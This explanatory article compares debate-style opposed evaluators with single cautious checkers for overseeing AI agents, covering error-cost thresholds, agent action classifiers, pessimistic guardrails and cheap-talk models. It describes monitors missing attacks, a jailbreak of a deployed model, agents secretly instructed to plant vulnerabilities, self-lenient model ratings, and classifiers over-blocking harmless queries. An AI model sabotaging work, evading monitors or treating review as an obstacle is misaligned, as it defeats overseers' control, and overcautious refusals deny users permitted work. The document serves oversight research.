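# Two Opposed Evaluators or One Cautious Checker in AI Oversight

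## The two designs and the errors they are meant to prevent

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. For example, a software company may let an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, make so many changes to its code that nobody on the staff has the time (or, for some changes, the skill) to tell whether each one is sound. The overseer then has to rely on an evaluator, a person or another AI system that assesses the agent's work and reports on it. Evaluators make mistakes, and some favour one verdict whatever the facts. Researchers and companies deal with this in two broad ways. The first is an opposed pair, two evaluators whose rewards favour opposite verdicts, with a judge who hears them and decides. The second is a single cautious checker, one evaluator that rejects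 an action unless it is sufficiently sure the action is safe.

### Why the evaluators need watching

Part of the trouble is volume. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief wanted to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review) per engineer. The company reached that goal in the tenth month. Each reviewer then had about twice as many changes to review, automated review came to cover more changes than human review, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. Reverts and later fixes stayed flat, so there is no sign here that the code got worse. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a weaker drop in human review in open-source AI projects. Human review was less common for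 changes with traceable AI authorship, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, though the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor.

People who do check an agent's actions still approve dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session and, partway through, swapped one permission prompt for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The coding agent's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an engineer at work. But people approve 97% of these prompts in ordinary use, which does not suggest that they read them closely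 either.

AI evaluators have a different weakness, which is that they can overrate work they have just produced. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had language models rate code patches either in a fresh conversation or straight after writing them. In the fresh conversation, the ratings separated working patches from broken ones with a score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score fell to 0.89 when the model rated its patch in the same reply in which it had written it, and the ratings of broken patches were the most inflated. The inflation came from the layout of the conversation, since simply telling a model that the work was its own had little effect.

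Economists define bias as the gap between the outcome an evaluator prefers and the one the judge would want if fully informed. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) represent this gap with a single number, *b*. Let θ stand for the facts of the case and *a* for the action. The human's payoff is −(*a* − θ)², which is highest when the action fits the facts. The AI system's payoff is −(*a* − θ − *b*)², which is highest when the action differs from the facts by exactly *b*. The human may know neither the size nor the direction of *b*. This definition doesn't require an AI system to want things as a person does, because Bergemann and colleagues allow "AI preferences" to be shorthand for coherent behaviour. A model that reviews its own patches too leniently behaves as if its *b* pointed towards approval. An evaluator with no bias can still be wrong through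 ignorance or inattention, as when a tired tester clicks "approve" for the sixtieth time.

### Misses and false alarms

Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 code changes, and 10 of them are harmful. For example, one leaks a password and another deletes customer records. The other 990 are fine, but the overseer does not know which changes are harmful.

A miss is the approval of a harmful change, and a false alarm is the rejection of a harmless one. If 10 of 1,000 changes are harmful, an overseer who approves everything raises no false alarms and is right 99% of the time, but misses all 10 harmful changes. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of oversight when harm is rare. Rejecting everything avoids those misses but produces 990 false alarms and prevents the agent from making any changes.

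The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are confusing because researchers disagree about which verdict counts as positive. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses "false positive" to mean a judge's endorsement of a wrong answer, which is a miss. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses it to mean a harmless action that the checker blocks, which is a false alarm.

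The two errors are rarely equally harmful. Elasky and colleagues point out that in training, a miss teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a false alarm only withholds reward from a good answer. In deployment, the harm from a false alarm depends on the safe default, which is whatever happens when the evaluator rejects an action. The agent may do nothing, ask a person, or try another route. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) includes such a baseline action among the agent's options at every step, and notes that too little caution permits unsafe actions while too much leaves the agent unable to act. The default is also only presumed to be safe. If one of the 990 good changes closes a security hole, rejecting it leaves the hole open.

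### One cautious checker

Anthropic's auto mode is a working example of the single cautious checker. The agent can read files and edit inside the project folder without a check, since the user can undo those edits. Most actions that could do more damage go to a classifier, itself a language model, which sees the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run. It does not see the agent's own prose, in which the agent might argue for a bad action, or the output of the agent's tools, where an attacker might have planted instructions. The classifier first makes a quick pass that errs towards blocking. It then reviews anything it flagged more slowly, with written reasoning, and the second decision stands.

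No opponent argues against the classifier or gains when it is wrong. Its caution comes from its instructions and from Anthropic's tuning on examples of harmful and harmless actions. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

OpenAI uses a closely related design in its coding agent Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewer is a separate agent because training pushes the working agent to finish its task, so it will tend to treat an approval step as another obstacle. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied 7. OpenAI instructs an agent whose action is denied to find a materially safer path or to stop and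 ask the user. The agent found another path after 4 of the denials and stopped after the other 3. Bergemann and colleagues model much the same arrangement, in which a weak monitor either lets a stronger system act or imposes a default.

A checker's rejections can themselves be reviewed. In a protocol from *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), an auditor flags answers as wrong, and a more expensive judge reviews every flagged answer. The judge also reviews a random share of the unflagged answers, so that errors can't stay hidden indefinitely if the auditor never flags anything.

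### Two evaluators with opposed rewards

An opposed pair usually has zero-sum rewards. Whatever one side gains, the other loses, so they cannot both gain by colluding against the judge. Bergemann and colleagues study a milder form of opposition, in which rewards only make one agent's incentives depend on what the other does. Three arrangements are described as opposed pairs, and they work rather differently.

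In the best-known design with opposed evaluators, two advocates argue before a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game in which two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to see that the passport matters once Alice has mentioned it. The design depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

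For each of the 1,000 code changes, one advocate would argue for merging and the other against. If the opponent wins, the change is not merged, which is the same safe default as with a single checker. If the judge is unsure, the design needs a rule for which side loses, which lawyers call the burden of proof. Placing that burden on the advocate for merging makes the opposed pair cautious too, so the two designs are not mutually exclusive.

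A generator and a critic form a more lopsided pair. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train one language model to play both roles on mathematics problems. The generator writes a solution, and the critic writes a critique of it. A weaker model, acting as judge, reads the problem, solution and critique and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The generator's reward, *r*, is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. If six votes go to the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards sum to one rather than zero, but this doesn't change either side's best strategy. A rejected solution isn't blocked, but it earns less reward, so training makes the model less likely to write similar ones. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also train the model with a judge that sees only the problem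 and the solution, without a critique.

Elasky and colleagues also call their set-up debate, and it too has a critic, but the critic may agree with the proposed answer, and both sides can win or lose together. The reward matters more than the name here, so the critic is closer to a second opinion than to an opponent.

An attacker and a defender may not exchange arguments at all. The attacker looks for harmful actions that get past the defender's checks, and a successful attack is itself proof that the checks failed. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode, strengthened the classifier against the attacks that Apollo shared, and had Apollo test it again, partly on attacks it had held back. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo also advised Anthropic on how to improve the defence, which a pure opponent would not do. The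 announcement gives no matching figure for false alarms, so the classifier may have become better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, or it may just be blocking more of both.

All three arrangements differ from using several evaluators with the same goal. *Privacy Washing* (2026) had models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI look for contradictions in privacy policies. On one set of documents, they reported a contradiction in 6.5%, 13.0% and 16.4% of cases respectively. The models differed widely in strictness, but none was rewarded for another's mistakes, and such a panel may share blind spots that voting won't reveal. Overman and Bayati also combine overseers with the same goal. They add up how far each overseer's score for an action departs from its score for the baseline, and the agent needs a better reason to act as that sum grows. Because the scores are combined into one sum,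 this design is still a cautious checker.

### Where the designs come from

Both designs have precedents in court procedure. Parisi (2002), in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, traces the distinction between adversarial and inquisitorial procedure to twelfth-century European law, where only a private party could start an adversarial case but the authorities could start an inquisitorial one themselves. The distinction later came to depend on the role of the judge, who is largely passive in common-law countries and leads the inquiry in countries such as France. The parallel with the cautious checker is loose, because an inquisitorial judge is a single investigator but not an especially cautious one. In 1988 Richard Posner defended the adversarial system and Gordon Tullock the inquisitorial one, and later models have not settled the matter. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures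 in Arbitration*, found opposed parties strictly better for the arbitrator, while Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, found that neither regime dominates. Economists have also studied biased advice. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed adviser whose interests differ from the decision-maker's and who in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, concluded that competition among advisers is not generally enough to bring out all the relevant facts when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. The belief that competition does bring them out is an old one, which Gentzkow and Kamenica also find behind the protection of a free press. In 2018 Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI,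 applied the adversarial idea to the training of AI systems, with formal arguments by analogy to complexity theory and one small experiment on images of digits.

### Fewer errors, or different ones

A drop in misses proves little by itself, because any checker can reduce misses by rejecting more. Anthropic's two-pass classifier illustrates the tradeoff. The strict first pass alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and lets through 6.6% of harmful ones. Adding the second pass changes these rates to 0.4% and 17%. At these rates, the first pass alone would produce about 84 false alarms and an average of 0.7 misses on the 1,000 code changes, while the full system would produce about 4 false alarms and 1.7 misses. The second pass would therefore prevent about 80 false alarms but let through one more harmful change on average. These numbers are only illustrative, because the 17% rests on just 52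 real cases and the rates are for commands, not code changes. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

It would be a real improvement if the overseer caught, for example, nine of the ten harmful changes instead of eight while still rejecting only four good ones. Elasky and colleagues report a similar result in three of their five pairings of models, where adding a critic cut the rate at which judges endorsed wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected right ones stayed roughly flat. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference. Their critic was also free to agree, so the gain may have come entirely from adding a second reader that was better than the judge at spotting mistakes, rather than from opposition. Evaluating either design therefore means asking whether it reduces errors overall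 or only exchanges one kind for the other. For an opposed pair, it also means asking whether the opposition caused the improvement or the extra information would have produced it anyway.

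## How a single cautious checker decides

A checker can rarely establish for certain that a code change is harmful. At best it has a probability, which it must turn into a verdict. How cautious it should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### From a probability to a verdict

Let *p* be the probability that a change is harmful, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Approving the change costs *M* if it is harmful and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost of approval is *pM*. Rejecting it costs *F* if it is harmless and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost of rejection is (1 − *p*)*F*. Rejection is cheaper when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

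*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, the checker should reject any change with more than a 1/100 chance of harm. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the threshold drops to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Only the ratio matters, so the overseer doesn't have to decide how bad either error is on its own. In both cases, the checker is right to reject a change that has a 98% chance of being fine, though it may look broken when it does. Drug regulators face the same trade-off when they decide how much evidence a new medicine needs.

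The formula assumes that *p* is calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred of the changes given a 1% probability are harmful. It also assumes that rejecting a harmful change does no damage. *F* should include any damage from rejecting a harmless change, such as a security hole left open.

In the running example, 10 of 1,000 changes are harmful, so a checker that cannot tell harmful changes from harmless ones should give every change a 1% probability of being harmful. If a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, 1% is exactly the threshold for rejection, and approving everything is as bad as rejecting everything, because both are equivalent to 990 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, approving everything is equivalent to 10,000 false alarms and rejecting everything is still equivalent to 990, so the checker should reject everything.

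### Moving along the ROC curve

The checker scores each change by how suspicious it looks, and the overseer chooses the cut-off score above which the checker rejects a change. Each cut-off gives a catch rate (the share of harmful changes rejected) and a false-alarm rate (the share of harmless changes rejected). Plotting the catch rate against the false-alarm rate for every cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the bottom left, where the checker rejects nothing, to the top right, where it rejects everything. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal between those corners, and a good checker's curve bows towards the top left.

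The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful change scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Khullar and colleagues found areas of 0.99 and 0.89 for language models rating code patches. Changing the cut-off could not fully make up for the drop from 0.99 to 0.89.

Making a checker more cautious moves it up and to the right along its curve. It catches more harmful changes and rejects more harmless ones, but its ranking of the changes from most to least suspicious stays the same. To raise the curve, something has to alter that ranking, such as a more capable model, access to more of the code, or an opponent who points out a flaw.

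Suppose one setting of a checker catches 90% of harmful changes and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless ones, while a stricter setting catches 98% and raises false alarms on 20%. The average results on the 1,000 changes are as follows, with the harm from errors measured in units of one false alarm.

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, out of 10 harmful changes | 1 | 0.2 |
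| False alarms, out of 990 harmless changes | 49.5 | 198 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 99 | 148.5 | 217.8 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 | 1,049.5 | 398 |

The lenient setting is better when a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms. The two settings are equally good at about 186 false alarms per miss, and at 1,000 the strict one is much better. At that ratio, the lenient setting is slightly worse than rejecting every change, although it catches nine out of ten harmful changes.

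The threshold formula gives the same answer. The settings differ only on changes that the strict one rejects and the lenient one approves. On average, there are 0.8 harmful changes and 148.5 harmless ones in this group, so the chance that one of them is harmful is about 0.5%. That is below the 1% threshold and above the 0.1% threshold.

The strict setting depends on the checker's skill. An overseer who kept the lenient setting and rejected further changes at random until false alarms reached 20% would catch only about 92% of the harmful changes. The checker catches 98% because it ranks most of the remaining harmful changes near the cut-off.

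The same arithmetic applies to the two passes of Anthropic's auto mode classifier. If 1% of commands were harmful, the strict first pass alone would be the better checker whenever a miss was more than about 77 times as bad as a false alarm. Adding the slower second pass reduces false alarms but increases misses, so the published rates don't show whether it makes the classifier better at telling harmful commands from harmless ones or just more lenient.

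### Caution built into beliefs

So far the checker has had a single probability of harm to work with. But when an agent proposes something nobody has tried before, several theories about the result may fit the evidence equally well. Suppose there are four such theories, and three predict no chance of harm while the fourth predicts a 3% chance. A checker with a 1% threshold would approve the proposal if it used the average, 0.75%, but reject it if it used the worst estimate, 3%.

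In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) design an idealised agent that applies the worst-case rule to its own plans. The agent keeps a list of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions, and weights them by prior plausibility and by how well they have predicted events. It selects models from the most probable down until their combined weight exceeds a share β of the total. It then scores each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of those models and picks the plan with the highest score. A higher β brings in less likely models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

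A pessimistic agent of this kind seldom explores, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. Deferring to the mentor is the safe default, and the agent does so when the mentor seems likely to get much more reward than the pessimistic plan would, or when every plan has a worst case of zero reward.

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Imagine a model identical to the true model of the world, except that the reward is zero for ever after some event *E*. Until *E* happens, the two models make the same predictions, so evidence cannot distinguish them. If β is high enough, the altered model stays among those the agent considers, and any plan that brings about *E* has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or asks the mentor. The designers don't have to describe *E* or even think of it, provided that recognising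 it is not too hard a computation for the agent's class of models.

If *w* is the twin's initial weight, the probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least 1 − (1 − β)/*w*. If *w* is 0.001, β must be 0.99999 for this bound to reach 99%.

The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones. A first successful redesign of a company's software is as unprecedented as a first disaster, so a very pessimistic agent will probably leave both to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter show that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that its chance of asking for help falls to zero, but they put no limit on how long this takes. The result also requires the agent's list of models to include the true world, and the agent is practical to compute only when that list is very simple. Pessimistic reward models apply the same idea to scoring answers during training.

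In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply worst-case reasoning to a guardrail, a checker that blocks an agent's actions. They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, all consistent with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can fail if that member is in the minority, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is never below that member's estimate. Some theories are much less plausible than others, so the guardrail also has to weigh plausibility.

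When the observations are independent draws from an unchanging source, the guardrail can use the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, this theory's estimate of the probability of harm is never too low, but they do not say how much data is enough.

An agent's actions affect what it observes, so its data are seldom independent. For this case, the guardrail ranks the theories by plausibility and keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It uses the highest estimate of harm from the theories it keeps. If α is less than δ times the initial weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm at every moment and for every action.

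This guarantee is strong, but it requires a very small α. If the true theory started with a weight of 1% and the overseer wants 95% assurance, α has to be below 0.0005. With α that small, even a theory that the evidence has almost ruled out can block an action. The overseer also doesn't know what weight the true theory started with, and the guarantee doesn't apply if the true theory is missing from the list.

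In principle, the guardrail can also protect against tampering. The theories "harm occurs" and "harm is recorded" make identical predictions until somebody interferes with the records. If α is small enough, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until then, so it can reject the first attempt at tampering if tampering is harmful under the "harm occurs" theory.

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a small game. An agent has ten levers and up to 25 pulls. Each lever gives a random reward around an average that depends on a hidden pattern, and the agent learns about the pattern from each reward. If a reward exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the most rewarding levers are also the most dangerous. A guardrail forbids any lever whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a threshold.

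Over 10,000 games, the guardrail with α near zero rejected almost every lever, so the agent seldom died but earned little. With α near one, the guardrail rejected few levers, and the agent died often but earned more, until early deaths began to cut into its earnings at the loosest threshold. At middle values of α, the guardrail did about as well as a simpler one that averaged over all the theories, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. Worst-case reasoning therefore let the designers adjust how cautious the guardrail was, but there is little sign in this game that it produced a better checker than averaging did.

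Even a guardrail given the true risks allowed many deaths when it permitted levers with up to a 10% chance of exploding. Twenty-five pulls at 10% each carry a 93% chance of dying, so a threshold that looks strict for one action may be too lax for a long series. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, and also ask how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

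### Setting the level of caution by experience

Both of those designs rely on a list of theories that includes the true one. Overman and Bayati's method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, avoids this requirement by raising the level of caution after harmful actions and lowering it after safe ones. It combines several overseers' scores into one cautious rule.

The agent proposes several actions and gives each a score, *U*, for how useful it expects the action to be. One of the proposals is always the baseline, *a*₀. Each overseer, *i*, then gives every proposal a score, *q*ᵢ. The penalty for an action *a* is the sum of the gaps between its scores and the baseline's:

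Δ(*a*) = Σ |*q*ᵢ(*a*) − *q*ᵢ(*a*₀)|.

The system takes the action with the highest value of *U*(*a*) − λΔ(*a*), where *U* is usefulness, Δ is the penalty, and λ is the level of conservatism. Suppose a thorough patch has a usefulness of 1 and a minimal patch, the baseline, has 0.25. If ten overseers each score the thorough patch 0.1 away from the baseline, the penalty is 1. At λ = 0.5 the thorough patch has a value of 0.5, so the system chooses it. At λ = 0.8 its value is 0.2, so the system chooses the minimal patch. The penalty adds up absolute gaps, so an action also incurs a penalty when the overseers score it much higher than the baseline.

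After each action the system observes a loss, ℓ, which in the simplest case is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a safe one. It then replaces λ with λ + η(ℓ − α), where α is the rate of harm the overseer will tolerate and η sets the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a safe one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 safe actions to undo the effect of one harmful action on λ, so the rule steers towards one harmful action in twenty.

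Overman and Bayati prove that over the first *n* actions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/*n*,

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ and λ̄ is the level at which the agent always chooses the baseline. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the situations. It requires a baseline that never causes harm, a penalty above zero for every other action, and a reliable observation of each loss. Losses that arrive up to *D* steps late add at most *D*/*n*.

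This guarantee holds even when the overseers are bad. If their scores barely separate harmful actions from the baseline, λ rises until the agent does very little. The quality of the overseers determines how much useful work the agent can do at a given rate of harm, much as the ROC curve does for a single checker, and λ sets the position on the curve.

The guarantee would be nearly worthless for the 1,000 code changes, because only 1% of them are harmful and approving everything would meet a target of 5% harm. A lower target doesn't help much. If λ had to rise by 3 to force the baseline, with η = 0.3, the second term of the bound would still be 1.1% after 1,000 actions. The rule also adjusts only after harm has happened. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement checks on individual actions.

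The test used 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each issue, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. In about half the cases, the agent had secret instructions to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. The least thorough patch was always clean and served as the baseline. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each received the patch and four random project files, and scored the patch without being told what kind of vulnerability to look for.

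| Setting | Patches with a planted vulnerability | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% |
| Target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of planted vulnerabilities stayed close to the target throughout, but the benefit from the overseers' judgement is less clear. Ignoring their scores and choosing at random, with a 9% chance of picking the thorough patch and the baseline otherwise, would also have let through vulnerabilities in 5% of cases. It would have solved about 13.5% of the issues, against 14.3% for the method. Across the six targets, the method solved between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points more issues than this kind of random choice, or about one to four more out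 of 300. A patch can also pass the tests and still carry the vulnerability, so some of the "solved" issues have patches that a company would not want.

The method has an advantage over the lottery because nobody has to know the rate of harm in advance. When Overman and Bayati raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% partway through the test, the method stayed within about two points of its target. A majority vote with an adjustable threshold rose well above it.

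The results were better in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games with labels for ethical violations such as deception and theft. In one game, an unconstrained agent had a violation rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the reward was 55.5. A lottery between the unconstrained agent and the always-safe one would have earned about 46 at that violation rate. At the strictest target, 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the reward was 39.5, which is no better than a lottery. These averages come from ten runs each and vary a good deal.

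Both experiments gave the system a baseline that was safe by construction and told it after each choice whether that choice had been harmful. A real overseer may have neither. In the games, the designers chose the baseline using the same violation counts that defined the loss. The method tolerates feedback errors that average out over time, but a well-hidden vulnerability repeatedly causes harmful choices to be labelled "safe", and those errors don't average out. An overseer who could reliably spot such vulnerabilities afterwards would have less need of the method.

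### What caution costs in deployed classifiers

Anthropic runs classifiers on conversations with Claude to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company set the thresholds during development. Anthropic fixed a false-alarm rate for each main classifier instead of weighting false alarms against missed attacks. It chose the threshold at which the classifier would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how successful attacks were. If two classifiers have the same false-alarm rate, the one that stops more attacks makes the better trade-off between the two errors at that rate.

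Checking every conversation with a large model is expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper one in front of it. In one version, the small model costs about a third as much as the large one, reads everything, and passes on roughly 10% of the traffic. The total is about 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the cost of running the large model on everything. The small model can flag conversations on weak evidence because the large one reviews whatever it flags. In the final system, the first check is done by a probe, a simple formula applied to internal activations that Claude computes anyway. The probe helped cut the cost to less than a fortieth of what the original single large classifier cost.

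Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic and adds about 1% to computing costs. The first generation had raised refusals by 0.38% and computing costs by 23.7%. *Exstill* (November 2026), a paper on processor design, still cites the newer system's figures as Anthropic's estimates. It also notes that OpenAI monitors all of its Astra model's tool-using work outside the company for misaligned behaviour, at what OpenAI calls a significant computing cost.

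A false-alarm rate of 0.05% is low, but harmful requests may be much rarer. If one query in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with a weapon, a million queries would contain 10 attempts and produce about 500 false alarms. Even if the classifier caught all 10, about 98% of the queries it blocked would be harmless. Under the threshold formula, blocking them is still worthwhile if a miss does more than about 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is very plausible for a biological weapon.

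Anthropic chose a far stricter setting for its more capable model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. Blocked queries go to a less capable model, so a false alarm is less disruptive than an outright refusal would be. At launch, Anthropic said that at least one of the model's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure counts sessions and includes justified blocks, so it is not comparable with the 0.05%.

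According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker model.

Anthropic also tightened its cybersecurity safeguards after a jailbreak (a way around a model's restrictions) led to US export controls on the model. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

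In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should allow, retrained it, and reported that about 85% fewer biology queries were sent to the weaker model. The company says the classifier has become better at distinguishing harmless queries from dangerous ones and still generally triggers on harmful content. But Anthropic gives no miss rate, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from better accuracy and how much from a looser setting.

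In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards in its coding tool. Part of that drop comes from a policy change rather than a more accurate classifier. Anthropic now lets the model search for software vulnerabilities, so some requests that used to count as harmful no longer do.

The newest version keeps strong safeguards for the general public. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model under another name. Vetting gives the checker information that the query doesn't contain. A question about growing a virus may be above the threshold when an anonymous user asks it but not when a vaccine laboratory verified by Anthropic does.

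## Opposed advisers who offer only words

The checkers in the previous section could be wrong about a code change, but they reported what they concluded. A biased evaluator may instead slant its report to get the outcome it prefers. Economists call a report cheap talk if the evaluator gives up nothing to make it and the judge cannot verify it. An example is the remark "this change looks risky", unlike a failing test that anyone can rerun. In models of cheap talk, the evaluators are usually called advisers, and the judge knows the direction and size of each one's bias. Economists use these models to work out what the judge can still learn.

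### One biased adviser

Suppose a company can give a code change any amount of testing from 0 (none) to 1 (its full programme). The adviser knows the amount the change deserves, θ, while the judge knows only that all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The adviser makes a report, and the judge then chooses an amount *y*. Their losses are squared as before, with (*y* − θ)² for the judge and (*y* − θ − *b*)² for the adviser, where *b* is the adviser's bias. An adviser with a bias of 1/9 therefore always wants about 0.11 more testing than the change deserves. The adviser is cautious if *b* is positive and permissive if it is negative. Sobel and Crawford introduced this kind of model, and the later ones in this section build on it.

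If the judge believed every report, an adviser with a bias of 1/9 would report 0.61 for a change that deserves 0.50. Subtracting 1/9 from each report wouldn't help, because the adviser would then add 2/9. The judge can always ignore the adviser, who then has no reason to say anything meaningful. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. The judge chooses 0.5 every time, with an expected loss of 1/12, or 0.0833.

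A vague report can be credible where a precise one is not. Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", with a cut-off at *t*. The judge responds with the midpoint of the range in question, *t*/2 after "low" and (1 + *t*)/2 after "high". For the adviser to use the words as intended, it has to be indifferent between them when θ is exactly *t*. Its favourite amount, *t* + *b*, must then lie halfway between the judge's two responses, which gives

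*t* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With *b* = 1/9, the cut-off is 5/18, or about 0.28. The judge chooses 0.14 after "low" and 0.64 after "high". For a change that deserves 0.2, a cautious adviser would like 0.31. The adviser truthfully says "low" because 0.14 is closer to 0.31 than 0.64 is.

A less biased adviser can distinguish more intervals. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model shows that each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. As a result, *k* intervals are possible only if the bias *b* is less than 1/(2*k*(*k* − 1)). Two intervals require a bias below 1/4, three require one below 1/12, and four require one below 1/24. At 1/4 or more, the adviser can convey nothing. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gives a correct proof of the theorem.

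The adviser gains nothing on average from its reputation for exaggerating. The judge discounts the reports correctly, so the average amount of testing equals the average amount deserved, and the adviser's expected loss is the judge's plus *b*². Both would be better off if the adviser could bind itself to tell the truth, but once it has seen a particular change, it is tempted to ask for more testing than the change deserves.

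### A second adviser with the same leaning

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) adds a second adviser. The first speaks, the second hears the report and replies, and then the judge decides. Both advisers know θ exactly, so the second can help only by making the first more truthful.

Suppose two cautious advisers have biases of 1/40 and 1/9. On its own, the first can distinguish four intervals, with cut-offs at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the judge's expected loss is 0.0083. The second, on its own, can distinguish only two intervals, with a cut-off at 0.28, and the expected loss is 0.0332.

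Hearing both advisers does not help, because if the first overstates θ slightly, the second also wants extra testing and goes along. Krishna and Morgan prove that adding a second adviser with the same leaning and at least as much bias never improves on hearing the less biased one alone. Their proof covers equilibria in which a change that deserves more testing never gets less testing than one that deserves less.

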